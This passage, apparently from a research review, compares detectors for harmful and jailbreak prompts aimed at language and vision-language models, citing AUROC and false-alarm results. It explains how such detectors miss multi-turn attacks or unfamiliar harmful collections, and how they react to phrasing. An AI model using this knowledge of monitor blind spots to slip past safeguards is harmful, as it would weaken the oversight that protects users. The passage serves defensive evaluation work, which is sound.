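T3's results in other languages also don't show whether it detects harm or unfamiliar text. After training only on English prompts, the one-class SVM version had an AUROC of about 0.98 for toxic text in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has the same geometric signature in every language. But they describe taking the safe test examples from a held-out part of their own corpus, and with that design, a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also do well on the Japanese test. Testing T3 on harmless Japanese prompts would show which it detects.

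OR-Bench is a harder test for false alarms because it is built around harmless prompts that look harmful. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts, T3 had a false-alarm rate of 22% with the Gaussian mixture and 25% with the one-class SVM. DuoGuard's rate was 44%, but another supervised filter, LlamaGuard 3, had a rate of 15%.

Detectors for models that accept images as well as text have the same weakness. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training. In a simple test with one harmless collection, the Mahalanobis distance to 414 harmless training examples gave an AUROC of 0.994. The researchers then added unfamiliar harmless material, such as questions about medical images, to the test for JailDAM, an existing detector trained on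 harmless data. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. It still caught about 95% of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

The near-perfect score in the simple test is therefore weak evidence that the detector can recognise attacks. When all the harmless test data come from the training collection, a detector can score well by recognising that collection.

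### Training on examples of harm

Adding harmful examples to training can teach a detector to distinguish unsafe inputs from unfamiliar ones. In a broader test, the original JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.789. The researchers raised this to 0.915 by adding a second autoencoder, trained on harmful examples, and scoring each input by the difference between the two reconstruction errors. Their own detector, which compares an input's distances to harmless and harmful examples in the model's internal representations, reached 0.986, even though its training data lacked one of the attack types in the test.

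Supervised detectors can also fail on unfamiliar attacks. The same detector missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers gave it five to ten examples.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much worse failures in probes similar to the supervised one in the September 2026 study. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful collection. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections. They also flagged between 5% and 21% of an unfamiliar harmless collection.

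To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their form, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. Accuracy rose to 83% to 100% after the researchers rephrased the same prompts, so the probes had apparently learned the usual phrasing of collections of harmful prompts. They also reacted to single words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

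A detector trained only on safe requests could also rely on phrasing. Wang and colleagues found that counts of words and short phrases separated harmful datasets, including AdvBench, from harmless ones almost as well as probes did. T3's high AUROC on AdvBench may be partly due to the same differences in wording.

Each of their probes had only one harmful collection to learn from, so other supervised detectors might not fail so badly. The probe in the September 2026 study had more varied data, including safe and unsafe examples from the same collections, which makes phrasing a less reliable sign of whether a request is unsafe. But it reached its AUROC of 0.972 to 0.993 after training on labelled examples of the same unsafe behaviour it was tested on. Training the probe on two of the three unsafe categories and testing it on the third would give a fairer comparison with safe-only detectors.

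A detector can also combine supervised features with a boundary learned only from safe inputs. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, first train a classifier at each layer of a model to separate safe requests from plainly harmful ones. The classifiers' outputs form a short list of numbers for each input. An autoencoder trained only on the lists from safe inputs then flags inputs whose lists it reconstructs poorly. The training data contain no jailbreaks, yet the average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak was between 0.971 and 0.984 on three models. The lowest result for any single attack was 0.880. This method uses labelled harmful examples to learn which differences matter, whereas with SVDD alone, whoever supplies the features makes that choice.

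Chen and colleagues suggest adding safe-only detection to a supervised system, where it might catch kinds of attack that nobody has labelled yet. They do not recommend replacing supervised detectors with safe-only ones. They warn that an operator who faces many false alarms on new harmless requests may loosen the threshold and so let more unsafe requests through.
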